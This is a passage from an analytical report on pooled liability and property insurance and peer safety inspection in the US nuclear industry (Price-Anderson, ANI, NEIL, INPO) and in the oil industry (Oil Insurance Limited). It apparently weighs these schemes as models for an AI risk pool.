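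If an accident costs more than all this, the Act commits Congress to "thoroughly review" the accident and do what is necessary for full and prompt compensation. But the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from, and a later Congress would have to vote for it, so victims have a legal claim only to the first $16.26 billion.

### The master policy

The operators' promises are in a single insurance contract, the master policy, which the NRC keeps. The regulations reproduce its 1977 wording in eCFR's *Appendix I*. The owners of each reactor join through a certificate and sign a bond, a separate promise to pay whatever the insurers bill them under the policy. The dollar amounts in that version are long out of date. Two insurance pools shared the business at the time, and a reactor could owe them at most $5 million combined for one accident.

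After an accident, the insurers estimate how far the claims will exceed the first layer and bill the operator of every reactor for its share. Operators have at least 60 days to pay. The insurers must revise the estimate at least once a year, and then either bill for more or return the surplus. They must keep the money separate from their own funds and spend it only on claims and costs from that accident. Any interest belongs to the operators. If a certificate is cancelled, the operator must still pay what it already owes.

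The insurers take very little of this risk. They promise to pay out the premiums they receive and to cover operators' defaults up to a limit, currently $30 million for one accident and $60 million for all accidents together. The $30 million limit is less than a fifth of what an operator could owe for one reactor, and a company that failed to pay for ten reactors could leave a gap of $247 million in the first year. The guarantee excludes defaults by operators that were already insolvent when the harm occurred. A defaulting operator must repay whatever the insurers advance, with interest at three percentage points above the average yield on utility bonds.

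Unlike NEIL, the insurers can't bill the other operators again when one defaults, because each reactor owes a fixed proportion of the loss.

Each operator must sign an agreement under which the NRC pays any premium the operator doesn't, and the operator pays the NRC back. The payment gives the government a lien on all the operator's property. If the operator can afford to repay but doesn't do so within 120 days of a notice, the NRC will move to suspend its licence for 30 days, and can later terminate it. This is a strong threat against a company that can pay, but less useful against one in real trouble, since a reactor without a licence earns nothing. Under another clause, the NRC only "reserves the right" to pay on an operator's behalf, which leaves some doubt about how quickly it would act. Either way, taxpayers carry most of the risk that an operator defaults.

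To make default less likely, operators must prove every year that they could pay. They can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a line of credit, government securities in escrow, or a certified financial statement showing that enough cash would be available within three months. The statement is the weakest of these because it describes the company's finances before an accident.

### What happened after Three Mile Island

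No accident has required payments from the second layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island produced the largest number of claims under the Act. The insurers paid about $71 million for claims and litigation, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. Dozens of other incidents at commercial reactors have led to smaller payments.

Insurance was available to people near Three Mile Island by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend. Some families returned money, several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

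This is good evidence that insurers with adjusters ready can get small sums to people within days, but it doesn't show whether $15 billion could be collected from power companies.

### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

Under ordinary American law, an injured person usually has to prove that someone was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, which the Price-Anderson Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators and their insurers give up most of their usual defences, so claimants need to show only that radioactive material from the plant caused their injury or damage. This strict liability doesn't apply to lesser incidents, and courts have dismissed claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

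Under exclusive liability, only one company can be made to pay for an accident. American law still lets a victim sue others, such as the manufacturer of a faulty pump, but the operator's policy covers nearly anyone who may have contributed to the accident, apart from the federal government. The operator's insurance therefore pays instead of the manufacturer. Lawyers call this economic channelling. Victims don't have to work out which supplier made the mistake, and suppliers don't each need nuclear insurance. The drawback is that a supplier has less to fear from its own bad work, although an operator can still demand high standards in its contracts.

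Liability is also capped, at the total of the first two layers and the surcharge.

Critics consider the cap a subsidy. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding Nuclear Subsidies* (2021) counts the Act as a "major legacy subsidy" that underlies all civilian nuclear power. Critics argue that an industry that doesn't pay for its worst accidents can sell electricity for less than its full cost and has less reason to prevent those accidents. The public cost of Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Japanese government had to intervene.

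The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would be capped at $47.8 billion, because it counts each reactor as a separate incident. But the master policy treats harm from material released by several reactors as a "common nuclear occurrence", which could make the whole disaster one incident with a cap of $16.26 billion. Both figures are far below $90 billion.

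The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. Suppose one reactor could do $90 billion of harm, of which about $74 billion would fall on victims or taxpayers. The subsidy would be worth $740,000 per reactor per year if this happened once in 100,000 years of operating a reactor, and $7.4 million if it happened once in 10,000 years. The average premium for ANI's cover at a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. These probabilities are illustrative. ANI relies on its underwriters' judgement because there have been too few accidents to calculate a rate.

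Supporters answer that the Act gives victims more money, faster, than a lawsuit against one company would. According to the draft that Hanson approved, operators and insurers in the United States would supply more money than those of the next ten countries combined, with Germany second at $2.8 billion. ANI adds that without the cap every supplier would want its own policy. Insurers could then owe money under many policies for one accident, so they would offer less coverage on each. ANI's members benefit from the cap, but the argument is plausible because these insurers have limited capital to risk on reactors.

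Both sides have a point, because the Act can increase victims' compensation while making lawsuits a weaker deterrent. Suppose a company has one reactor, $5 billion of other assets and $500 million of insurance. Without the Act, a $90 billion accident would ruin the company, and the victims would get about $5.5 billion. With the Act, the victims would get $16.26 billion, but the company would owe at most $166 million in retrospective premiums.

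The cap causes only part of the lost deterrence. If Congress abolished it and kept the equal shares, the company would owe about $940 million for the same accident, still far less than the $5 billion it could lose on its own. Most of the lost deterrence comes from splitting the bill equally among 95 reactors, and any pool that divides losses without regard to fault will have the same problem.

American operators still have reasons to be careful that don't come from the liability scheme. An operator that has a meltdown also loses its reactor and the income from it, and the NRC can close an unsafe plant long before anyone sues. Those threats probably matter more to a plant manager than a retrospective premium does.

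### Inspections by an insurer the operators don't own

American Nuclear Insurers also tries to prevent accidents. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers inspect the plants, recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller, and collect information for setting premiums. They also review operational events and planned changes to a plant. They work independently of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but keep in touch with both to avoid duplicating effort.

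ANI inspects most closely where its own money is at risk. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that the pool began as protection against a major accident, but that claims over workers' routine radiation exposure were becoming a more realistic source of losses. Its periodic inspections were therefore also meant to protect it against those claims. By contrast, ANI has little financial reason to care how far the damage from an accident exceeds $500 million. A $15 billion disaster would cost its members the same as a $1 billion one, apart from the $30 million guarantee.

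The premium depends partly on engineering. ANI considers a reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, then compares its operating history with that of all the other reactors it insures, including radiation releases and regulatory performance. It lowers the premium for a good record and raises it for a bad one. But size and location usually matter most, and a safety manager can't change either. If a poor record added 20% to a premium of $1.1 million, the operator would pay $220,000 more a year, which is trivial for a company that runs a reactor. For the second layer, ANI charged every reactor a flat $30,000 in 2019 for its guarantee and administration, regardless of engineering.

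ANI's board represents insurers, not power companies, so comparing it with NEIL might show whether ownership makes an insurer better at preventing accidents. ANI shows that outside insurers can inspect reactors and charge more for bad ones. It would have leverage over operators whoever owned it, because they must have liability cover, the NRC can suspend a licence without it, and no other pool sells it.

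Comparing the two insurers can't show which one prevents more accidents, because both oversee the same American plants, as do the NRC and the industry's own inspectors.

ANI also resembles a mutual. The operators don't own it, but they already gain from one another's good years and lose from one another's accidents. ANI sets aside about 75% of each first-layer premium to pay claims and after ten years returns part of what is left, depending on the whole industry's losses. By 2018 it had returned more than $782 million, or 62% of what it had set aside from premiums paid up to 2008. NEIL, the power companies' own insurer, reinsured 27.1% of ANI's liability cover in 2019, so a full $450 million loss would have cost NEIL about $122 million.

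The liability scheme gives reactor operators no say in how other operators run their plants. Each could owe $158 million per reactor for another operator's mistake, but the master policy gives none of them the right to inspect another operator's reactors.

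## Peer inspection in the nuclear industry and what it did for safety

Reactor operators examine one another's plants through a separate organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the power companies founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it. Dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has cover most of INPO's budget of about $110 million, and members' chief executives fill most of its board.

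INPO has no legal power. The NRC checks whether a plant obeys federal rules, while INPO's teams compare the plant with the best practice in the industry. The fullest recent description of INPO is a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. The chapter is a good source on INPO's procedures but is less neutral about its achievements.

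### How an evaluation works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews, with teams of 18 to 25 people, alternate with smaller visits, and INPO sends more people to plants with weaker records. It has about 305 permanent employees and borrows roughly 70 more from utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time. It expected another 650 people to join for short assignments in 2025.

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, an INPO inspection team of about 20 spent two weeks studying a plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week writing its report. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on long-term loan from utilities. The rest joined for that one inspection and could not come from the company under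 review.

The teams watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, and examine maintenance, engineering, training and radiation protection. They also look for weaknesses in how people work, such as managers who don't follow up on known problems. INPO discourages box-ticking and doesn't write its reports as checklists.

INPO matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't, so its inspectors tend to know as much as the people they inspect. The drawback is that the inspected companies pay for the inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial under this arrangement. It has also criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

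### Grades, peer pressure and shared warnings

Each evaluation produces a grade from 1 (best) to 5, which INPO gives to the company's chief executive at a final meeting. The grades are never made public, but once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in private and shows them the grade of every plant in the country. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, about 40% of the sites then had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the meeting gets the industry's whole top level "focused on the poor performer", and other companies may offer to lend that plant staff.

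If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO also makes sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a company has failed to report.

Between evaluations, members report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO, the most urgent within six business days. INPO analyses the reports and sends the whole industry warnings in four grades of seriousness. Members must act on the recommendations in the two most serious grades, and the next evaluation team checks whether they did.

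These warnings are confidential too, which has kept some safety information from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, describes a safety valve that several plants had set wrongly. The NRC was drafting a public notice about it in 1990, but dropped the notice because INPO sent its own warning to the operators. The NRC dropped about 12 notices for this reason in two years, during which it published about 180 others.

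INPO told the auditors that publicity would make plant staff less candid and lead companies to defend themselves instead of improving. The argument is plausible, since few engineers would describe their own mistakes to a visitor who might publish them. INPO also expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage and to keep its documents out of lawsuits. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how well INPO does its job.

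### What INPO's findings mean for a plant's insurance

NEIL has its own engineers, but it has also used INPO's work for four decades. In 1984 it made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric. GAO found in 1991 that NEIL received these reports but the liability insurers did not. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, NEIL still reviews the evaluation reports for problems that could affect a member's insurability, and the results affect insurance rates, as they did under the South Texas policy.

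NEIL also requires its members to join INPO, according to Trout (2024) in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a slightly looser rule, under which a company that leaves INPO must promptly tell NEIL and show how it will arrange equivalent oversight. No company had tried this by 2011, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed withdrawing cover from one that did. A company that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance it needs to run its reactors.

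The grade's effect on a plant's insurance premium probably matters much less financially than an outage, although the oil spill commission called the incentive "tremendous". If a bad grade had added 20% to South Texas's premium of $4,785,000, the plant would have paid $957,000 more. A 1,250-megawatt reactor that stops for one day loses 30,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $1.2 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. The 20% and the $40 are only illustrative, but they suggest that a manager would worry more about an outage, or about the annual meeting, than about the premium.

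### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept in the control room. The best record of INPO's part in the affair is a long letter that its president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988. One of the utility's senior executives forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

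INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was in trouble. In December 1984 its inspectors found that performance was declining and that managers were widely unwilling to confront poor work, and they told the company's two top executives. INPO moved the next evaluation up to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". When the company's managers responded defensively, he wrote again, sent a small team to check on progress, and met the two executives privately about a mistake with the reactor's control rods. In the autumn of 1986 another evaluation found some improvement and improved the grade from 5 to 4.

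INPO's warnings did not cause the shutdown. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. According to Pate, the engineers complained to management about the crews, got nowhere, and then told the NRC. Stello, the NRC's executive director, confirms in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that the NRC issued the order after receiving information that same month. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but the documents from the time are better evidence.

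INPO also seems not to have known how bad things were. The company's internal investigation later collected reports of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Pate concluded that the situation had been worse than management had told INPO. Inspectors who visit about once a year, on dates the plant knows in advance, are unlikely to see this kind of behavior.

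INPO put the most pressure on the company after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC without reviewing it properly with the panel. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach to managing its reactors had not changed. The company still told the NRC in September that the problems lay mainly at the plant. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman responded with the strongest "tongue-lashing" a spokesman had ever heard him give. That month INPO evaluated the plant again and returned its rating to 5. Pate then sent his letter to the board and asked the company to share it with the NRC, the plant's co-owners and NEIL. Several top executives lost their jobs, including the chief executive and the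 chief operating officer, according to Trout, who draws on the scholar Joseph Rees.

INPO had identified the underlying problem and told the people who could fix it 27 months before the shutdown, but it couldn't make them act until the plant was idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. The NRC also had little effect before 1987, although it fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors. NEIL was entitled to INPO's reports throughout, yet Pate's chronology lists no action by NEIL before the shutdown. Peach Bottom is good evidence that peers can diagnose bad management and help to remove it, but weaker evidence that they can do so in time.

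According to *Changing Business as Usual*, an INPO grade of 5 now triggers a shutdown, whereas Peach Bottom kept running with one for most of 1986. The paper reports that no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

### Davis-Besse

Fifteen years after the Peach Bottom shutdown, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid. The water evaporated, and the acid left behind ate through more than six inches of steel. An NRC inspection team reported that only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, still kept the cooling water in.

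Signs had appeared for years. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the owner, FirstEnergy, saw boric acid on the lid in 1998 and blamed a leaking flange. Filters in the containment building, which normally lasted a month, also began to clog, and by June 1999 workers were replacing them much more often. The company misread that sign too. During a refuelling outage in 2000, somebody showed the NRC's resident inspector the rust and acid on the lid.

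The NRC's staff later drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection. FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The NRC's brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists among the causes the agency's own failure to use available information when it assessed the plant.

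At its usual pace, INPO would have evaluated Davis-Besse once or twice between the 1998 outage and the discovery of the corrosion. Peer inspection didn't stop the damage, and because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, the public can't tell whether its inspectors missed the corrosion or noticed signs of it and failed to persuade the company to act.

The system of shared warnings also failed at Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy concluded that its staff had not correctly applied "key industry information" about boric acid. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the staff knew nozzles would eventually crack, but expected to hear of the problem at other plants first because theirs was fairly new. Sharing incident reports can therefore lead a plant's staff to feel safe because no other plant has reported a problem yet.

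An earlier failure at the same plant suggests that inspectors who look mainly at how well people work can miss a hole growing under a crust of acid. In the summer of 1984, an NRC team examined how Davis-Besse was managed. Not long afterwards, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC decided that it needed to inspect the equipment itself, and replaced the teams that had concentrated on management. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were similar to the work of those earlier teams, but more comprehensive.

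In response to the discovery, INPO began sending specialist teams to plants in 2003 to look for leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems behind the incident.

### Did peer inspection make the plants safer?

The best-known case for INPO is Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees argues that each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. After the accident, the utilities saw that the worst operator in the country could ruin the business for everyone, which made each company a hostage of the others. They created INPO to deal with that threat from within the industry. In his account, INPO relies less on rules than on a shared idea of what a responsible operator, supervisor or executive does, and executives realised that it had real power because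 of Peach Bottom. Rees explains well why rivals or neighbours would accept criticism from one another. But his history of how this pressure works can't show how many accidents it prevented, and he wrote before Davis-Besse.

Plants have improved. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, the median plant's capability factor, roughly the share of its possible output that it is able to produce, is now above 93%, and workers' total radiation dose is close to its record low. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, and INPO admits that its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level is proving difficult. These figures also cover fairly common events, while the disasters that matter most are too rare to produce a trend.

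It is difficult to work out INPO's share of the credit, because every operator belongs to it and no group of American plants went without. Other things changed during the same decades:

- The federal regulator also changed its approach. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the improvement since 2000 to a strong NRC, its new focus on the largest risks, and the companies' own safety culture, as well as to INPO. NEI is the industry's trade association and has no obvious reason to understate INPO's part.
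- Some of INPO's work replaced the NRC's. The NRC's management inspection teams visited ten plants in 1981, but from 1982 the NRC cut this to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The plants gained only the difference between the two.
- Operators gained experience. Staff who have run the same reactor for 20 years should make fewer mistakes than those who have run it for two, whoever inspects them.
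- About half of the country's commercial reactors changed owners.

From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities with regulated prices sold reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others (difference-in-differences). She found that safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation.

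The method compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others. Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 2 a year to 1 at the sold reactors and from 2 to 1.3 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales would be the difference between the two declines, or 0.3 fewer shutdowns a year. The decline of 0.7 that both groups shared would cancel out. This assumes that the sold reactors would otherwise have improved at the same rate as the rest. If buyers had picked plants that were about to get better anyway, the estimate would be too high.

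The effects of INPO, the NRC and experience would mostly cancel out in a comparison of sold and unsold plants, because both groups had all three. The study therefore can't show whether INPO works, but it does show that INPO doesn't deserve credit for the whole improvement, since some of the gain at the sold plants came from new owners and market prices. Hausman's summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, is more cautious than the paper's abstract. She writes that safety did not get worse and may have improved, and that managers in competitive markets have good reason to avoid incidents, since a reactor that is shut down has no electricity to sell.

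The study also suggests that peer inspection can work among competitors. The new owners competed in wholesale markets, remained in INPO, and ran their plants at least as safely as before. This is only mildly encouraging for an AI risk pool, because power companies compete on price for an identical product and have few trade secrets to protect from one another.

Bizet (2017) used a natural experiment to test whether closer local monitoring of French nuclear plants changed how managers behaved. Managers followed the rules on reporting incidents more faithfully, but they did not take more care over safety. Fellow operators know far more about reactors than local monitors do and can offer help, so the result may not apply to INPO's inspections. It is still a reason not to treat a rise in reported incidents as a sign of danger, or more candid reporting as proof of safety.

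INPO probably made American plants safer, mainly by finding weak management early and spreading lessons between companies, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Conditions that helped

INPO had several advantages that other industries may lack:

- Its members were rarely direct rivals. In its early years they were mostly utilities with regulated prices, so a company lost no customers by showing another how it maintained its pumps. Michael Bromwich, then the head of the US offshore drilling regulator, warned that oil companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology, and frontier AI developers have at least as much to hide.
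- A regulator stood behind the inspectors. Philadelphia Electric could ignore INPO for two years, but it couldn't restart its reactors without the NRC. *Changing Business as Usual* contrasts this with a voluntary programme that began in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".
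- The plants used similar technology. American reactors come in a small number of designs and stay in one place, so a cracked nozzle at one plant is a useful warning to many others. Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive of ExxonMobil, told the oil spill commission that his industry keeps moving to new environments with new equipment.
- All the companies shared a reputation. The public was unlikely to distinguish a good operator from a bad one after a meltdown, and the liability scheme would bill them all for it. There were also few enough chief executives to fit in one room.

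A shared reputation was not enough by itself to make nuclear utilities set up peer inspection. They depended on one another's safety just as much before 1979, but they did not create INPO until one of them had a meltdown.

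## Oil Insurance Limited: paying for losses after they happen

Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) is a Bermuda mutual that charges its members for each loss over the following five years. A refinery fire this year raises every member's premium for the next five, including the refinery owner's. OIL does not require engineers to inspect its members' plants, and under its 2013 rules a careless refiner paid the same rate as a careful one. It has lasted more than 50 years, although its membership fell by more than a third after the hurricanes of 2005.

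Sixteen oil companies, including Gulf, Phillips Petroleum and Standard Oil of California, founded OIL in 1972, according to Wikipedia's *Oil Insurance Limited*. Commercial insurers had stopped offering them enough cover for some kinds of catastrophe. At the 40th anniversary meeting, OIL's president recalled that the insurance industry had little confidence the new company would survive (Oil Insurance Limited, 2012). The company changed its name to Everen in June 2022 (Carrier Management, 2022), but most public descriptions of its rules use the old name.

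### Who can join

The most detailed of those descriptions is Marsh's *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL)* (2013), which the broker wrote with OIL's help. An applicant had to meet four main conditions:

- **Size:** at least $1 billion of gross assets, meaning the original cost of its property, plant and equipment plus the book value of its inventories.
- **Business:** at least half of its assets or revenue in energy, which OIL defined broadly enough to include power stations, chemicals and mining.
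- **Credit:** an investment-grade rating, or a financial analysis by OIL if it had no rating. OIL could ask an unrated company for security, such as a bank's letter of credit, and required it from members whose ratings later fell too low.
- **Record:** an acceptable loss history over the past ten years and a strong record on health, safety and the environment.

The asset and credit tests were the same in March 2022, when members voted to count biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture as energy, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Oil Insurance Limited broadens definition for energy operations* (2022).

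To join in 2013, a new member paid only its first premium and $10,000 for a share. Its voting rights grew with the premiums it paid and its years of membership. The credit test matters more than it would at an ordinary insurer, because members owe OIL money for years after it pays a claim.

By the end of 2024 the mutual had 72 members, the most since 2005, according to Bernews' *Everen Declares $350 Million Dividend* (2025). It insures more than $4 trillion of energy assets.

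### What the policy covers

OIL mainly provides first-party cover. It pays for damage to members' property, including damage from terrorism, and for bringing a runaway oil well under control and redrilling it. Its main liability cover is for pollution. For most members, this covers only sudden and accidental pollution that they discover within 40 days and report within 120.

The policy excludes lost income, war, wear and tear, defective parts, and liability to third parties for anything other than pollution. If a refinery exploded, OIL would pay to rebuild it and could pay a farmer whose land was covered in oil, but it would not pay a neighbour injured by the blast.

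A sister company, now called Everen Specialty, sold energy companies excess liability insurance. Mereo (2026), an outside insurer, announced in May 2026 that it would take over this business and its underwriting team from 1 June. Everen Specialty still handles claims on its old policies. Mereo did not say why Everen Specialty gave the business up, so the sale is only weak evidence that liability is harder for an industry to insure than property.

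The most OIL would pay a member for one loss rose from $250 million in 2008 to $300 million in 2013 and $450 million by March 2022. Claims Journal (2014) reported that the limit would rise to $400 million in 2015, an increase most members had asked for in a survey.

OIL also caps what it pays all its members together for a single event. The cap was $900 million in 2013 and $1.2 billion from 2015, both three times the individual limit. If OIL has kept that ratio, the cap is now $1.35 billion. If an earthquake under the 2013 rules had cost each of five members $300 million above their retentions, their claims would have totaled $1.5 billion, and OIL would have paid each of them $180 million instead of $300 million. NEIL's cap is tighter, at one full limit instead of three.

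### How members pay for losses

OIL does not negotiate a price with each member. It uses a formula called the Rating and Premium Plan, which worked like this in 2013:

1. Each member divides its gross assets among eight sectors, such as offshore production, refining and electric utilities. An auditor certifies the figures.
2. OIL multiplies the assets in each sector by a weight for that sector's risk, and adjusts for the member's limit and deductible (its retention). The result is the member's weighted gross assets. In Marsh's example, $3 billion of offshore assets counted as about $5 billion.
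3. OIL divides the member's weighted assets by the total for all members. This gives the member's pool percentage, its share of that year's losses. The percentage is locked in, so selling half its assets the next year would not reduce what it owes for this year.
4. OIL pays the claims, then collects the money from members in five equal annual instalments.

A member's premium in any year is therefore the sum of the instalments it owes for the previous five years. Leaving out expenses, and writing *p* for its pool percentage and *L* for the members' pooled losses:

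premium in year *t* = ⅕ × (*p*ₜ₋₁*L*ₜ₋₁ + *p*ₜ₋₂*L*ₜ₋₂ + *p*ₜ₋₃*L*ₜ₋₃ + *p*ₜ₋₄*L*ₜ₋₄ + *p*ₜ₋₅*L*ₜ₋₅)

A new member has no share of past losses, so it starts by paying a premium based on the losses OIL expects in the member's first year. The formula replaces that premium in steps of 20% a year.

OIL bills members every year for past losses, whereas NEIL collects premiums in advance and keeps its capped call on members for emergencies. OIL's plan is in some ways closer to a shared loan than to ordinary insurance. It spreads a loss across companies and over time, but the members as a group eventually pay all of it.

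OIL still needs its own money to pay claims before the instalments arrive. In March 2013 it had $7.2 billion of assets, of which $3.9 billion was surplus, and it did not rely on reinsurance. When Bermuda's regulator and the rating agency S&P assessed OIL's capital, they also gave it some credit for what its members would owe if they left. A member whose share of any pool exceeded 30% had to post collateral in advance.

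A member could leave at the end of any year if it gave notice by 30 September, but it had to pay all its remaining instalments at once, a payment OIL calls the withdrawal premium. Auditors typically made even members with no plans to leave report the amount in their accounts as a possible debt. UK government guidance describes OIL membership as a minimum five-year commitment. That may reflect older rules, but the effect is similar, since a company that leaves must still pay for the past five years of losses.

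### A refinery fire under the plan

Suppose a fire does $260 million of damage to a refinery owned by a member with a pool percentage of 2%. The member's deductible is $10 million, so the insured loss is $250 million.

In 2013 all members had to share 60% of such losses through the main pool, Pool A. For this fire, that comes to $150 million, or $30 million a year for five years. The refinery's owner pays 2% of each instalment, which is $600,000 a year and $3 million in total. Any other member with a 2% share pays the same.

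Who pays the remaining 40%, or $100 million, depends on which option the owner chose before the fire. The owner could leave that part uninsured, share it with other members through a second pool (Pool B), or in effect borrow it from OIL and repay it over five years through a retrospective premium.

| Owner's choice for the remaining 40% | OIL pays the owner | Owner repays alone | Owner's final cost |
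|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | $150 million | Nothing | $113 million |
| Pool B | $250 million | Nothing | About $15 million |
| Retrospective premium | $250 million | $20 million a year for five years | $113 million |

The final cost includes the deductible and the owner's 2% share of the pooled losses. The figure for Pool B assumes that the owner also has 2% of that pool. For a loss of the same size, Marsh calculates $110 million for the first and third options because it leaves out the $3 million the owner pays through Pool A.

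The choice greatly affects moral hazard. An owner in Pool B bears about 6% of the damage, and the other members pay nearly all the rest. An owner that chose the retrospective premium bears 43%, so it has much more reason to spend on fire prevention. It still gets the full $250 million when it needs to rebuild.

If another member with a 2% share left OIL after two instalments, it would immediately owe the remaining three, which would total $1.8 million for its Pool A share of this fire.

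Oil Insurance Limited (2016) later announced that members had approved a rewrite of the plan that removed the "Legacy Retrospective Premium Plan", so the third option probably no longer exists. An earlier proposal would have merged the two pools and let each member choose to insure between 60% and 100% of its limit.

### The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005

The plan came under the most strain after two bad hurricane seasons. In 2004 OIL lost $548 million, mainly because Hurricane Ivan moved slowly across the oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. OIL had 83 members at the time (Claims Journal, 2005). The next season, which included Katrina and Rita, cost it $2.8 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007).

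Spread over five years, $2.8 billion comes to $560 million a year, compared with OIL's total premiums of $672 million in 2012. As premiums rose, OIL also cut its cap on payouts for a single event from $1 billion to $500 million. Many of the members affected had no property near the Gulf.

Nine members left on 1 January 2007. Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1* reported that they held about 12% of OIL's weighted assets. They faced a combined bill of $200 million for leaving, according to Insurance Insider's *OIL leak costs ex-members $200mn*. If their share of the unpaid losses was also about 12%, all members together still owed roughly $1.7 billion.

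More departures followed. World Insurance Report's *The Oil Group of Companies* counted 12 members that did not intend to stay after the June 2007 renewals, nine of them regulated utilities. Insurance Insider's *OIL departures gather momentum* reported 13 departures, many of them probably the same companies.

The utilities had two good reasons to leave. An electricity company with inland power stations was paying for damage to offshore platforms, and could expect to do so again after the next big storm. The hurricanes had also raised energy prices, which helped most of OIL's members afford their higher premiums, but few utilities gained from those prices, and the regulated ones had little ability to absorb the extra cost.

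This is an unusually visible kind of adverse selection, because the utilities could tell from geography that they were overpaying, without secret information about anyone's safety. Each departure also left the remaining members with a larger share of future storm losses.

The withdrawal premium limited the damage because the nine companies could not leave their $200 million of past losses for the others to pay. But it covers only losses that have already happened. A company owes that money whether it stays or leaves, so even a large withdrawal premium gives it little reason to stay if it thinks future premiums will be unfair.

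In August 2008, nearly three years after Katrina, OIL was still settling claims from the 2005 hurricanes and was speeding up settlements to resolve them (PropertyCasualty360, 2008). It had also cut its premium rates by 12.5% within the year.

### New rules for storms

In March 2007 OIL's members voted to treat Atlantic storms separately in calculating premiums, according to Business Insurance's *OIL increases aggregation limits* (2007). They raised the event cap to $750 million, starting in June. They also allowed a "top up pool" for members that wanted more storm cover. Those members could share the extra risk among themselves, or OIL could buy reinsurance for it.

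By 2013 the rules for Atlantic storms were much stricter than those for fires or earthquakes:

- OIL paid only 60% of a member's loss, up to $150 million per storm and $300 million a year.
- All members shared the first $300 million of OIL's storm losses each year.
- Beyond that, only members with property in the danger zone paid. Onshore and offshore property had separate pools, so the owner of a coastal refinery did not pay for platforms at sea.

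Suppose storms cost OIL $700 million in a year. A utility with 2% of the main pool and no property near the Gulf would once have owed $14 million. Under the 2013 rules, it would have owed 2% of the first $300 million, or $6 million, and the companies with property in the region would have shared the other $400 million.

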